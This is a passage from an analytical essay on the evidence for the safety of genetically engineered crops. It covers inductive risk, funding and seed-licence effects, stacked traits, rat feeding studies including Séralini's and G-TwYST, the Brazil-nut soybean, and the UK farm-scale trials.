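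Lacey applies the same reasoning to the belief that the world has no alternative to engineered crops. Regulators who hold this belief may tolerate gaps in the safety evidence because they see hunger as the greater danger. But they can't support it without research on the alternatives, such as agroecology, which tries to combine good yields with biodiversity and local control. Lacey thinks the evidence favours agroecology, but accepts that further research might prove him wrong.

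### The charge that opponents manufacture doubt

Lacey was partly answering two philosophers, David Magnus and Philip Kitcher, who fault the opponents of engineered crops. All three draw on agnotology, the study of how people create and maintain ignorance. In a chapter of Proctor's *Agnotology* (2008), Magnus argues that campaign groups exaggerate scientific uncertainty to make the public doubt the mainstream view that most engineered organisms are safe. Kitcher complains that opponents dismiss reports of minimal environmental risk because the reports serve "monied interests". He adds that the opposition is largely European, and that many who speak for the world's poor are impatient with it. According to a review of his 2011 book *Science in a Democratic Society* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he sees this opposition as one sign that scientific authority is eroding, along with American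 anti-Darwinism and the controversy over climate science.

Hansson similarly complains that activists still invoke the uncertainties behind the 1974 moratorium, which he thinks research settled long ago. Breeders who transfer or edit genes now know very precisely which changes they have made to the DNA, whereas the outcome of an ordinary cross is still random. But Hansson also says that plant metabolism is so complex that breeders must check even well-founded predictions by experiment. Critics are therefore not manufacturing doubt when they ask for these experiments, though they may be if they ignore the results.

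Lacey concedes that some opponents would object whatever the evidence showed. He defends others, many of them in poor countries such as Brazil, who want regulators to study farming systems. He thinks these critics must show that the existing evidence is inadequate, and either produce contrary evidence or propose specific research. They should also explain why so many scientists accept the claim anyway. The scientists' interests matter only in that explanation, so it is not enough for a critic to say that Monsanto paid for a study. Lacey partly meets this standard himself. He proposes specific kinds of research, but he lists other people's criticisms of past safety assessments without judging whether they are correct.

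### How much evidence is enough

Researchers who agree on a question still have to decide how much evidence will settle it. Biddle's *“Antiscience Zealotry”?* gives the example of the hypothesis that a certain dose of a pesticide raises the risk of cancer. Manufacturers lose sales if scientists wrongly accept the hypothesis, and farm workers may get cancer if scientists wrongly reject it. Philosophers call the chance of such an error inductive risk. Because some risk always remains, anyone who declares the evidence sufficient is implicitly weighing these consequences.

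The threshold for statistical significance affects which harms a study can find. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 new foods are harmful, and the strong test detects 80% of those at the usual 5% level. If the researchers adopt a stricter level of 0.5% to avoid false alarms but don't enlarge the study, the difference between a food and its ordinary counterpart has to reach 2.81 standard errors to count as significant, instead of 1.96. The average harmful food in this example produces a difference of about 2.80 standard errors, so the study detects only half of the harmful foods.

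| False-alarm rate | Harmful foods missed (of 100) | Harmless foods flagged (of 900) | Chance of harm after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 4 or 5 | 5.3% |

The stricter rule wrongly flags about 40 fewer harmless foods but misses 30 more harmful ones. It makes fewer mistakes in total, but it is the better rule only if wrongly flagging a harmless food is at least three quarters as bad as missing a harmful one. That may be true if the harm is a mild stomach upset and the food would prevent blindness, but not if the harm is a fatal allergy. The researchers could keep both error rates low by using about 70% more subjects, but someone would have to decide whether the extra safety is worth the money.

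The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. This works well once a study is finished, since a regulator would learn more from the figures of 2.3% and 5.3% than from the words "no evidence of harm". But before anyone can calculate a probability, researchers must choose what to measure, in which animals and for how long.

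### Errors that enter before the data

Biddle, a philosopher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses the wider term epistemic risk for the risk of error at any stage of research. A toxicologist who tests a hormone-like chemical on an unusually insensitive strain of rat will get misleading data, however carefully anyone interprets them. Some philosophers call this inductive risk too, but Biddle prefers to keep the terms apart because the remedies differ. Changing the significance level will not help if the rats cannot show the effect.

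The way people define a problem is another source of error. Biddle cites the writer Mark Lynas, who declared in 2016 that "the GMO debate is over" because a report by the US National Academies had found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than others. This treats food safety as the whole debate. The journalist William Saletan would set aside risks that are not inherent in genetic engineering, such as those that come from patents. Biddle replies that people may judge a technology by its intended uses, and that companies develop engineered crops partly because they can patent and license them. Defining the problem narrowly also limits what people learn, because researchers have less reason to study risks that others consider irrelevant.

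The choice of comparison also matters. If an assessor compares an unsprayed engineered soybean with its unsprayed parent, the result cannot reveal residues from the weedkiller that farmers will use on the engineered one. Lacey argues that comparative assessment, as American regulators apply it, also starts from a presumption of safety and puts a heavy burden of proof on critics. The sociologist Brian Wynne says in *Reductionism in EFSA Risk* (2020), a set of slides from ENSSER, a European network of critical scientists, that such decisions by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) "reflect values" and need justifying. That is fair, but any design the critics proposed instead would also reflect values and need justifying.

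Biddle also describes the risk that a study will produce no answer. He calls this "power risk", though statisticians use "power" for the probability of detecting a real effect. Feeding studies that last 90 days in rodents may carry this risk. Many toxicologists accept them as the standard test, but others think that 90 days is too short to reveal chronic harm and that a clean result therefore gives no information about it. If they are right, making the study larger would not help, but making it longer might.

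These choices help to explain why experts who review the same literature disagree. Biddle reports that Sheldon Krimsky found eight systematic reviews from 2008 to 2014 on the health effects of engineered foods. Some found evidence of significant risks, some found none, and some reached no general conclusion but called for more tests. Biddle attributes much of this disagreement to reasonable differences over which errors matter most. But reviewers also differ in which studies they include and how much weight they give them, and relying on badly designed studies is a mistake whatever the reviewer's values.

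### Crops that combine several engineered traits

Whether anyone looks for a harm can also depend on assumptions about biology. Breeders often cross two engineered plants to produce a "stack", a plant with both parents' traits, such as weedkiller tolerance and insect resistance. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Australia ask for less testing of a stack whose parents have passed, unless they have reason to expect the traits to interact. European law treats a stack as a new engineered organism that needs its own data.

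Rocca and Andersen looked for the source of this disagreement in eight scientific papers that took an explicit position on stacks (*How biological background assumptions influence scientific risk evaluation*, *Life Sciences, Society and Policy*, 2017). Four held that assessors can infer a stack's safety from tests of its parents, and four held that some questions require new evidence. Rocca and Andersen found that both sides had the same evidence available, and that neither conclusion followed from it without an unstated assumption.

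Steiner and colleagues (2013) and Agapito-Tenfen and colleagues (2014) take opposite sides on the risks of stacks, plants bred to combine engineered genes from different parents. Both groups accept that conventional breeding constantly creates new variation but hardly ever a new danger, and that crossing an engineered plant with a conventional one produces no more detected variation than an ordinary cross. Breeders make stacks by the same method of crossing and selection, so Steiner and colleagues conclude that stacks are no more dangerous. This follows only if the same method sets off the same biological process. Steiner and colleagues also assume that a gene and its protein behave in the stack as they did in the parent. If so, the only remaining question is whether the new proteins affect each other, which assessors can often predict by checking, for instance, whether both act on the same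 metabolic pathway.

Agapito-Tenfen and colleagues assume instead that the process may change when a plant carries several inserted genes, and that a gene's behaviour may depend on what surrounds it. If they are right, finding no harm in the parent plants does not show that a plant combining their inserted genes is safe, so that plant needs its own tests.

The assumptions also affect which tests each side trusts. People who expect stacked crops to behave like their parents are satisfied when selected nutrients and traits stay within the usual range. Their opponents object that such tests cover only problems already known from earlier plants, and want to compare many proteins at once. One such comparison found differences between a stacked maize and its parents, but nobody knows whether the differences matter for safety.

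Rocca and Andersen identify the premise that each side has to defend. They recommend testing these premises against current biology and, where that does not settle the matter, considering the consequences of being wrong. Their sample cannot show how common either view is, because it has just eight papers and they chose only papers that had taken a side.

*Considerations on the risk assessment of genetically modified plants* (Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues, 2026), a statement by EFSA's expert panel, reviewed all 61 applications for stacks (plants that combine engineered traits) that the panel had assessed by the end of 2025. In none of them did the comparison with ordinary plants indicate an unexpected interaction between the traits. If the 61 are typical, then by the rule of three at most about 5% of such stacks have an interaction that these comparisons would have revealed. The panel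 concluded that developers may not always need to run field trials of a stack, provided that its traits come from newly added proteins and none of these proteins redirects the plant's metabolism. This limit makes sense because 60 of the 61 stacks included tolerance of a weedkiller and 46 included insect resistance, so the record is weak evidence about more unusual stacks.

The trials may have found no interactions because there were none or because they measured the wrong things. When the panel assessed a maize that combined three engineered traits, it suspected from what it knew of the separate traits that two of them might interact, and asked for measurements of nitrite and nitrate. Neither is on the mandatory list for maize, so the routine comparison would not have tested this suspicion. Testing for every possible interaction is impractical, because a plant with six engineered traits has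 57 possible combinations of two or more. Europe's approach of predicting likely interactions and then testing for them is a reasonable compromise, provided that the people making the predictions understand the traits well.

### Who could get the seeds

Seed licences can prevent scientists from pursuing good questions. Monsanto's standard licence in 2008 barred growers from planting harvested seed for research or giving it to others for that purpose. Other seed companies had similar rules. In 2009 a group of entomologists at American public universities protested that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions" about engineered crops.

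The licences were an obstacle to good feeding studies as well as to fieldwork. Anyone could buy engineered maize in a shop and feed it to rats, but in a well-controlled study, researchers compare the engineered crop with a nearly identical unmodified line, ideally grown beside it. For that, they need seed they are allowed to plant.

Biddle writes that a patchwork of agreements has since loosened the restrictions, though licences still impede many scientists. The only empirical study of the problem he knew of was a survey by Leland Glenna and colleagues (2015) of entomologists who work on engineered crops. In it, 31% said an industry partner had hindered their research on how well the crops work or how they affect the environment. The survey was limited and did not cover toxicologists or nutritionists. It shows that companies hindered some research, but not that the research would have found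 harm.

### Who pays, and what they publish

According to Lacey, most of the studies that regulators consider come from scientists employed or funded by seed companies, and the companies keep many results confidential. *GMO Science For Sale*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, adds that companies are unlikely to pay for research that might hurt them. It quotes Cornell professor Elson Shields, who saw a "dramatic erosion of public funding" over 30 years. Even if researchers reported every result honestly, this problem would remain, because it concerns studies that nobody does.

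Two reviews compared the results of published studies with their authors' ties to industry. Johan Diels and colleagues (2011) examined 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of engineered products. Articles with an author employed by industry were much more likely to favour the product, but industry funding on its own made no significant difference. Thomas Guillemaud and colleagues (2016) examined 672 articles on insect-resistant crops and found conflicts of interest in 40% of them. Favourable results were 50% more frequent in those articles than in the rest. The articles covered how well the crops work and for how long, so this is only indirect evidence about safety research. Neither review proves bias, since companies may test products that they already have reason to think will do well. Still, the association is a reason to give a favourable company study somewhat less weight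 until somebody independent repeats it.

Even when a suitable study would probably detect harm, a lack of reported harm can be weak evidence of safety if the study may not have been done or published. Suppose, as before, that a food has a 10% chance of causing harm and a suitable study would detect the harm 80% of the time. If there is a 30% chance that anyone does the study, and half of the results that show harm reach the public, a real harm has a 12% chance of becoming known. Someone who hears of no harm can then lower the probability of harm from 10% to about 9%, while someone who has read a study that found no harm can lower it to 2.3%. A regulator with confidential data may therefore have good reason to be confident in a food's safety when the public does not, unless the public has good reason to trust the regulator.

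### How far independent studies answer the complaints

Defenders of engineered crops reply that independent scientists have found no convincing evidence of harm either. Lacey admits that independent studies have not produced compelling or definitive evidence against "no risk". But he says that there have been relatively few such studies, largely because companies withheld seed, and that a growing number give preliminary evidence of serious risks. The defenders' reply has become stronger since the 2009 protest, partly because publicly funded European teams have run feeding studies lasting up to two years.

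The reply largely answers the complaint about funding for the crops and outcomes that such teams have studied. A critic who distrusted a company's rat study because the company paid for it should find a public study with the same result more persuasive, and should say so. The reply also shows that the seed restrictions were never a complete barrier. It is weaker on how many studies the restrictions prevented, because the completed studies cannot show what the others would have found. A public study of one type of maize also cannot make up for confidential data on another. Lacey and Millstein both want regulators to assess engineered crops case by case, and defenders who say that each food's safety should be judged by its own assessment have to accept the same rule.

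Repeating a study independently doesn't expand the range of harms it can detect. A university laboratory that repeats a company's 90-day study will also miss harms that take longer to appear, and neither study will detect resistant weeds or displaced farm workers. People who disagree about crops with stacked traits could read a hundred more publicly funded routine comparisons and still disagree about whether the right things were measured. Answering those complaints would require funding for longer studies, broader chemical profiles and research on working farms.

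## Controlled tests of engineered crops and foods

Researchers have already run some controlled tests, including two-year rat studies and trials on working farms. But the first test of almost every engineered crop is a chemical comparison with its parent. The developer grows the crop in field trials beside a nearly identical line that lacks the new gene, and sends samples of both to a laboratory. Chemists there measure nutrients such as amino acids, fats, vitamins and minerals (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019, *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*). They also measure natural toxins, "anti-nutrients" that hinder digestion, and other active compounds such as plant oestrogens.

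### How large a chemical difference matters

Two plots of maize never match exactly, so assessors have to decide how large a difference to worry about. They usually base this margin on several ordinary commercial varieties that the developer grows in the same trials. The spread among those varieties shows how much a compound varies in food that people already eat. Assessors then use an equivalence test to check whether the engineered crop differs by less than that margin. A crop can therefore pass despite a statistically significant difference, as long as the difference is small. It can also fail when no significant difference is found, if the measurements are too imprecise to show equivalence.

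This kind of margin measures how familiar a level is, and only indirectly how dangerous it is. It allows larger changes in compounds that vary more in nature. If commercial potatoes contain 20 to 150 milligrams of a toxin per kilogram, an engineered potato with 120 could pass even if its parent had only 40. That may be harmless, since people already eat potatoes with 150, but someone who switched from the parent to the new variety would get three times as much of the toxin.

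The comparison also covers only the compounds on the list. In *Republished study*, Séralini, Clair and colleagues (2014) compared a control diet with diets containing NK603, a maize that Monsanto engineered to survive its weedkiller Roundup. A standard analysis showed no particular differences. They also measured two compounds that assessors do not always ask for, and found 16 to 30% less ferulic acid and 21 to 53% less caffeic acid in the engineered diets. They suggested that the loss of these protective compounds might have harmed their rats.

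Steinberg and colleagues later measured caffeic and ferulic acid in their own NK603 diets. Caffeic acid levels were similar in the engineered and control diets. Ferulic acid readings were much higher in one batch of every diet, including the control, because one laboratory measured all of the acid and another measured only the part not bound to other molecules. Measuring more compounds can reveal more real differences, but it also produces more false leads to check.

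Sometimes the comparison is missing altogether. A developer asked EFSA to assess an engineered oilseed rape called MS11, but supplied data from a plant that combined MS11 with a second modification. EFSA's expert panel couldn't use those data to assess MS11 alone, so it reached no conclusion on the plant's composition, toxicity, allergy risk or nutritional value. It asked for new field trials and was still discussing the results in February, according to minutes from EFSA (2026). Nobody had found any harm from MS11, but the panel did not treat that as evidence of safety because it lacked suitable data on MS11 alone.

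### The potato that was its own warning

The ordinary food in a comparison can itself be harmful. In the 1960s Wilford Mills of Pennsylvania State University, working with the Wise Potato Chip Company, crossed a cultivated potato with a wild Peruvian relative known for resisting insects. The resulting potato, released in 1967 as Lenape, was well suited to making crisps because it had plenty of dry matter and little sugar. It also had high levels of glycoalkaloids, natural toxins that include solanine. Some samples exceeded 200 milligrams per kilogram, a widely used safety limit, and Lenape left the market in 1970.

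Solanine is a natural pesticide, so breeding for insect resistance can easily raise its level. Hansson cites Lenape as a case breeders should do all they can to avoid repeating, whatever their methods, because a gene's toxic effect does not depend on how it entered the plant. For about three years, a seller of Lenape could have said that it had no known harms. Chemists could already measure glycoalkaloids, and a routine analysis before 1967 would very probably have revealed the problem.

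If a Lenape potato had been engineered in 1968 and compared only with ordinary Lenape, the match would have been misleading because both would have been high in the same toxin. Including several other varieties in the comparison would have exposed the toxin, which is a good reason to include them.

### Why rats cannot eat a large dose of maize

Chemical analysis can miss a harmful compound that nobody measured, so European assessors also want studies in which animals eat the whole food. Usually, young rats eat it for 90 days. Researchers weigh the rats every week, test their blood, and finally weigh their organs and examine the tissues under a microscope.

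This design comes from tests of pure chemicals, where toxicologists can give rats hundreds or thousands of times as much as people consume. They look for the highest dose that does no harm and set the human limit well below it. For glyphosate, EFSA started from a harmless dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and set the acceptable intake at 0.5, a hundred times lower.

Researchers cannot feed rats a hundred times the normal amount of maize. Commercial rat diets already contain up to 33% maize, according to EFSA's *Assessment of genetically modified maize 1507 × MIR162 × MON810 × NK603*, and much more would crowd out other nutrients, so the rats might fall ill from poor nutrition. In that assessment, EFSA wanted more evidence that rats tolerate 50%, although it later accepted a study at that level. If maize makes up 5% of a person's diet, a rat on 33% maize eats about seven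 times that share, and a rat on 50% eats ten times that share.

This limits what the test can detect. Suppose an engineered maize contains 10 milligrams per kilogram of a new compound that injures rats only when it reaches 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of their feed. A diet with 33% maize contains 3.3 milligrams per kilogram, about one three-hundredth of the harmful concentration. Adding more rats to the feeding study would not reveal the harm, but a toxicologist who suspected the compound could purify it and test it at a high dose.

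Developers do not always test even the highest possible dose. In 2014 EFSA recommended that test diets contain 25% oilseed rape meal, but developers have used 15%. They have used 5% for sugar beet pulp, for which no recommendation exists. EFSA's *MS comments on whole food and feed inclusion rates in 90-day studies* (2026) records that several member states have questioned whether such diets contain enough of the test material to show an effect. EFSA asked national assessors for relevant research but received few studies, so it is unclear how much oilseed rape or sugar beet a rat could safely eat.

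### What a 90-day study can detect

The European Union funded the GRACE project to find out how useful such studies are. Zeljenková, Ambrušová and colleagues (2014), in *Ninety-day oral toxicity studies on two genetically modified maize MON810 varieties*, describe two of its trials. MON810 carries a bacterial gene for a protein that kills certain caterpillars. In each trial, one group of rats ate a diet with 33% engineered maize, another ate a diet with 11%, and a third ate a diet whose only maize was the most closely related conventional variety. Two more groups ate other conventional varieties, which showed how much rats differ when their diets contain different conventional maize.

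Each group had 16 rats of each sex. The team assumed that a difference smaller than one standard deviation (the typical spread among individual rats) was unlikely to matter, and calculated that 17 rats would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation. They rounded down to 16 because the rats lived in pairs. But two rats in one cage share their food and surroundings, so the statisticians counted cages instead of rats, and there were only eight cages per sex in each group.

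*Variability of control data and relevance of observed group differences*, a later analysis of five GRACE trials, reports that the chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation was 50% with 10 rats, about 75% with 16, and 85% with 20. For a similar study, Steinberg and colleagues reported that eight cages per group give at least an 80% chance of detecting a 30% rise in most of the usual measurements, such as organ weights. Some measurements, including blood fats and certain white cells, vary more between rats and would need larger groups.

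The GRACE researchers found no adverse effects that they attributed to the maize in either the 90-day trials or a one-year trial. *One-year oral toxicity study on a genetically modified maize MON810 variety* describes the design of the longer trial, which had 20 rats of each sex per group. Other researchers examined the livers from that trial for changes in gene activity. *Expression profiling of key pathways in rat liver* reports some changes in the stress-response genes of males, but no consistent response to the engineered maize in both sexes. These results are good evidence that MON810 doesn't alter a rat's liver or kidneys by a third within a few months, but much weaker evidence against a change of 5% or an illness that appears in one rat in a hundred.

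Feeding studies also produce false alarms. Researchers take 40 to 50 measurements, and at the usual 5% significance level, 50 independent measurements have a 92% chance of producing at least one significant difference by luck alone. A critic can therefore find something to cite in almost any study. To guard against this, toxicologists look for a pattern, such as an effect that grows with the dose, appears in both sexes or accompanies visible organ damage.

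Deciding whether a difference between groups is adverse requires judgement. In one of the 90-day trials by Steinberg and colleagues, females in all four groups that ate NK603 had less of the hormone oestradiol than the control females. The researchers did not consider this adverse, because the organs that respond to oestrogen looked normal. All four groups were compared with the same control group, so if those few control rats happened to have high levels, every other group would look low. The four low results are therefore weaker evidence of an effect than four independent comparisons would be. A second control group would have helped to show whether the difference was due to NK603 or to chance.

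EFSA sometimes rejects a study that found no harm. The first 90-day study of T25, a maize that tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate, had only two cages of five rats for each sex and diet. The grain had also never been sprayed with glufosinate, so the rats could not have reacted to any residue. *Assessment of genetically modified maize NK603 × T25 × DAS‐40278‐9 and subcombinations* explains that EFSA judged the study inadequate and that the developer ran another with eight cages and sprayed grain at 50% of the diet. *Assessment of genetically modified maize GA21 × T25* reports that the second study found no adverse effects from the maize.

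The first design had roughly a 25% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two groups, and the second about 75%. If the chance of such an effect was 10% beforehand and the false-alarm rate was 5%, finding no difference in the first study would lower the chance of an effect only to about 8%, and finding none in the second would lower it to about 3%. The missing weedkiller was a worse fault, because using more rats could not have corrected it, and it was also common. *Strategic science translation in emerging science* describes a review of studies of glyphosate-resistant soybeans by the researcher Marek Cuhra, who concluded that many of the crops fed to animals before approval had not been sprayed with glyphosate.

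### Séralini's rats

Ninety days is a small part of a rat's life. In September 2012, the French biologist Gilles-Eric Séralini and colleagues published a two-year feeding study of NK603 in rats, with photographs of rats that had large tumours. They divided 200 rats into ten groups, each with ten males and ten females. One group ate ordinary maize and drank plain water. Three ate different amounts of unsprayed NK603, three ate NK603 sprayed with Roundup, and three drank water containing Roundup.

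The researchers reported more and earlier deaths among treated females, more large tumours, and damage to livers and kidneys. Two of the ten control females died before the average lifespan of their group, compared with as many as seven of ten in some groups that ate engineered maize. By the end, five of the ten control females had mammary tumours, as did eight of the ten given the highest dose of unsprayed NK603.

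With so few rats, even differences this large could be due to chance. If 13 of the 20 females in the tumour comparison would have developed tumours whatever they ate, dividing the 20 at random into two groups would give a split at least as uneven as eight and five about 35% of the time. For deaths, a split at least as uneven as seven and two would occur about 7% of the time. That is more suggestive, but the seven deaths were the worst result among nine treated groups of females. The harm also did not increase steadily with the dose. Séralini and colleagues answered that substances that disturb hormones may do as much harm at a low dose as at a high one. This is possible, but the study still lacks one of the usual signs that a difference is real.

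EFSA judged the study's design and statistics too poor for use in a safety assessment (Nicole, 2012, *A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings*). The journal retracted the article in November 2013. Its editor had examined the raw data and found no fraud, but concluded that "no definitive conclusions can be reached with this small sample size" (*Elsevier Announces Article Retraction from Journal Food and Chemical Toxicology*, 2013). Another journal republished the article in June 2014, with an editor's note that republication implied no view of its content.

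Séralini and colleagues have a partial defence. They designed their study to test general toxicity, had no reason to expect tumours, and acknowledged that a cancer study would need 50 rats of each sex per group. They also followed Monsanto's own 90-day study of NK603, which used the same strain of rat and took blood measurements from ten rats of each sex per group. Anyone who rejects their claim of harm because the groups were small should also be cautious about Monsanto's claim of safety. Small groups do weaken the claim of harm somewhat more, because comparing tumour rates takes many more animals than comparing average blood levels.

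The table shows how group size affects both kinds of claim. It assumes that half of the control rats develop tumours, that a harmful food would raise this to 80%, that the chance of such harm was 10% before the study, and that the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| Rats per group | Chance of detecting the harm | Probability of harm after a positive result | Probability of harm after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
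| 10 | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| 50 | 90% | 67% | 1.2% |

In a test with ten rats, the food is still probably harmless even after a positive result, and a negative result barely changes the estimated probability of harm. If Séralini and colleagues had found no extra tumours, Monsanto could have cited their two-year study as evidence of safety, but it would have been very poor evidence.

Critics also objected to the strain, Sprague-Dawley, because these rats often develop tumours without treatment. *GMOs in animal agriculture* contrasts the study with a two-year study, funded by the Japanese government, that used 50 animals per group and a more suitable strain. The paper says the Japanese study found no harmful effects. The choice of strain may matter less than the number of rats. Steinberg and colleagues used a strain with fewer spontaneous tumours, but still found a mammary tumour rate of 44% in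 their control females, not far below the 50% in Séralini's.

### The two-year study that followed

After the dispute, the European Commission funded a better study of the same maize, called G-TwYST (GM Plant Two Year Safety Testing). Steinberg and colleagues ran two more 90-day trials, one with up to 50% maize in the diet, and a two-year trial with five groups of rats. One group ate a diet with 33% conventional maize, and the others ate 11% or 33% NK603, either sprayed with Roundup or unsprayed. Each group had 50 rats of each sex for the cancer study and 20 more that the researchers examined after a year. Interested groups, including critics, could comment on the plans beforehand and on the draft results, and anyone can see the raw data.

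Even groups of 50 rats are too small to reliably detect a modest rise in a rare disease. For a tumour that develops in 1% of control rats, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if NK603 maize raised the rate to about 16%. If the usual rate is 10%, the maize would have had to raise it to 32%. Even with 100 rats per group, the rate of the rarer tumour would have to rise ninefold for the study to be likely to detect it. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that toxicologists would often care about much smaller increases.

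The researchers found no tumours or other damage that they attributed to NK603. But 27 of the 50 males that ate the largest amount of sprayed maize died early, compared with 18 of the 50 control males, a statistically significant difference. Steinberg and colleagues point out that these males grew heavier in the second year, and that overfed rats tend to die sooner of pituitary tumours. But every group could eat as much as it liked, so unlimited food doesn't explain why this group became heavier than the others.

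Chance is a more convincing explanation. The team compared death rates for four diets in two sexes, and eight independent comparisons have roughly a one in five chance of producing at least one result this bad by luck. Males that ate the same amount of unsprayed NK603 died at about the same rate as the controls. Females on the suspect diet lived longer than control females, and across both sexes 44 of 100 rats on that diet died early, compared with 42 of 100 controls. A harm specific to males remains possible, since the data are compatible with up to about 37 extra deaths per 100. Some people also dismissed the extra deaths in Séralini's study as chance, and a repeat would be useful in both cases. However, a study five times larger than Séralini's did not reproduce the rise in mammary tumours, which weakens the case for his results.

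The trial is also weak evidence about residues of the weedkiller glyphosate. Grain from the sprayed plants contained at most 16 micrograms per kilogram, about a sixtieth of the European limit. All of the diets, including the control, contained between 30 and 140 micrograms from an unknown source, so the groups barely differed in how much glyphosate they ate. Some participants in the project's final conference wanted much heavier spraying, and the researchers replied that this would not be good farming practice. That is a fair answer if the question is about maize sprayed once, but it doesn't address what happens near the legal limit.

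Steinberg and colleagues tested for equivalence as well as significance in the measurements at three and six months. They set equivalence limits using data from rats fed ordinary maize in GRACE, and nearly all of the comparisons they tested fell inside those limits. They had no suitable earlier data for the measurements at one and two years, so they relied on expert judgement instead. The strongest kind of evidence, that any difference is smaller than a stated limit, was therefore available only for the first six months, although critics were mainly worried about later effects.

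### Do routine feeding studies add anything?

Steinberg and colleagues conclude that the added value of such feeding studies over chemical and molecular analysis "was not substantiated". Their three trials used 1,160 rats and found no hazard that the earlier assessment of NK603 had missed. They recommend animal feeding studies only when there is a specific suspicion to test.

The argument about sensitivity is strong. A test that can't deliver a high dose and detects only large effects is a poor way to search for unspecified hazards. The lack of new hazards is weaker support, because NK603 and MON810 had already passed other assessments and may be harmless, in which case the feeding studies had nothing to detect. To find out whether feeding studies detect harms that chemical analysis misses, researchers would have to include a food with a known harmful compound that is absent from the standard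 list.

Europe has nevertheless required a 90-day study for each new single modification since 2013, under a rule that the European Commission proposed and member states approved. EFSA responded with advice on how to carry out the studies. EFSA's *Taking stock of ~30 years of experience in risk assessment evaluations* (2026) summarises feedback from national assessors in 17 countries, which favours a 90-day study only when there is a clear hypothesis about a risk. EFSA presented this as the countries' feedback, not as its own advice, and noted that any proposal to require less data needs a solid scientific rationale.

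EFSA has gone further on plants that combine several engineered traits. Its panel adopted the statement on field trials for such plants in June 2026, according to the minutes of the *179th Panel Plenary meeting* (2026). Seed World's *EFSA Opinion Could Streamline Stacked GM Crops* (2026) reports that some estimates of how much of these plants people would eat may also be unnecessary.

The wish for fewer rat studies is consistent with the complaint that rats get too little rape meal or beet pulp. Finding no harm is weak evidence of safety when the diet contains little of the test food, and a clear hypothesis would help researchers choose the dose, the length of the study and the measurements. However, a study designed around one suspicion is less likely to reveal a harm that nobody suspected. Routine studies are also unlikely to reveal such a harm unless it is large, so dropping them would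 lose some protection, but probably not much.

### The soybean with a Brazil-nut gene

In the 1990s, researchers looked for a specific hazard in an engineered soybean and found it. Soybeans contain little methionine, an amino acid that farm animals need. To increase it, the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred added a gene for a methionine-rich protein from the Brazil nut, a nut that causes severe allergic reactions in some people. At the time, nobody knew whether this protein caused those reactions.

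In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1996, Julie Nordlee and colleagues tested the soybean on blood serum from people with Brazil-nut allergy. Allergic people have antibodies called IgE that bind to the proteins they react to. In serum from eight of nine people, IgE bound to the new protein. The researchers also did skin-prick tests on three people, using extracts of Brazil nut, the engineered soybean and ordinary soybean. All three reacted to the Brazil nut and the engineered soybean, and none reacted to the ordinary soybean, so the new protein was almost certainly the cause. *2S Albumin Storage Proteins*, a review of the protein's family, cites the same positive results. *The protein structure determines the sensitizing capacity of Brazil nut 2S albumin* notes that the soybean never reached the market.

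Nine people were enough to detect a major allergen because the researchers chose people with Brazil-nut allergy. If half of all people with the allergy react to a protein, the chance that at least one of nine samples will show it is 99.8%. If no sample had reacted, that would have been good evidence that the protein was not one of the nut's main allergens, but weaker evidence that it was not a minor one. If only a tenth of allergic people react, the chance with nine samples falls to 61%, and reaching 95% would take 29 samples.

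The routine tests would probably have missed this hazard. A chemical comparison would have shown more methionine, which was the intended change. Rats that had never developed an allergy to Brazil nuts could have eaten the soybean for 90 days without showing signs of harm. A trial in which 3,000 randomly chosen people ate the soybean might have included only a few with the allergy, and would have put them in danger. Nordlee's study was done without anyone eating the soybean, so it did not prove that eating it would make people ill, but the evidence was strong enough that selling it would have been reckless.

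The method works only when researchers know whom to test. If a gene comes from a bacterium that nobody eats, there are no allergic patients to supply serum. Assessors then check whether the new protein resembles known allergens and how quickly digestion breaks it down. Both checks are useful but imperfect. After digestion in a laboratory, the Brazil-nut protein keeps about a quarter of its ability to bind IgE, which fits the finding that many food allergens resist digestion. But soybeans contain a protein related to the Brazil-nut one, and in one study none of 23 people with soybean allergy had IgE against it. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, up to about 12% of such people might still react to it.

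### Testing crops on working farms

None of these tests measured effects on wildlife. In 1999 Britain began the Farm Scale Evaluations, which compared the weeds and small animals in fields of engineered and conventional crops. The engineered crops were beet, maize, and spring-sown and winter-sown oilseed rape, all modified to survive a weedkiller that kills most other plants. The worry was that farmers would control weeds so well that insects and birds would have less to eat.

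The researchers divided each field in two and sowed one half with the engineered crop and the other half with a conventional crop. Comparing halves of the same field removes most of the differences in soil, weather and farming that would otherwise hide an effect. They planned for about 60 fields of each crop and studied about 60 to 70. The planned number would give them roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference in the abundance of common groups of plants and animals. A 1.5-fold difference means a rise of half or a fall of a third, so the trials could easily have missed a fall of 10%. They were also of little use for rare species, which were absent from most of the fields, and for birds, which range over many fields.

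The results for the three spring-sown crops, published in October 2003, differed by crop. The engineered halves of beet and spring rape fields had fewer weeds and weed seeds than the conventional halves, and fewer of some insects, including butterflies in both crops. Engineered maize had more weeds than conventional maize, and more of some insects. The researchers reported on winter rape in 2005. The total number of weeds was similar in both halves, but the engineered halves had fewer of the broad-leaved weeds whose seeds many farmland birds eat.

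A general claim of "no evidence of harm to wildlife from GM crops" would therefore have been false for beet and spring rape, and "GM crops harm wildlife" would have been false for maize. As with the spread of resistant weeds, the effects came from how farmers used weedkillers, not from the inserted genes. A conventionally bred crop that tolerates the same weedkillers could have the same effects.

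Even the good result for maize depended on the weedkillers used on the conventional crop. Most of the farmers who grew conventional maize in the trials used atrazine or similar chemicals, which are very effective and which the European Union was about to withdraw. Without them, conventional fields would have had more weeds. Some of the researchers re-examined the data in 2004 and estimated that the engineered crop's advantage would then shrink by about a third.

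## Evidence from foods already on the market

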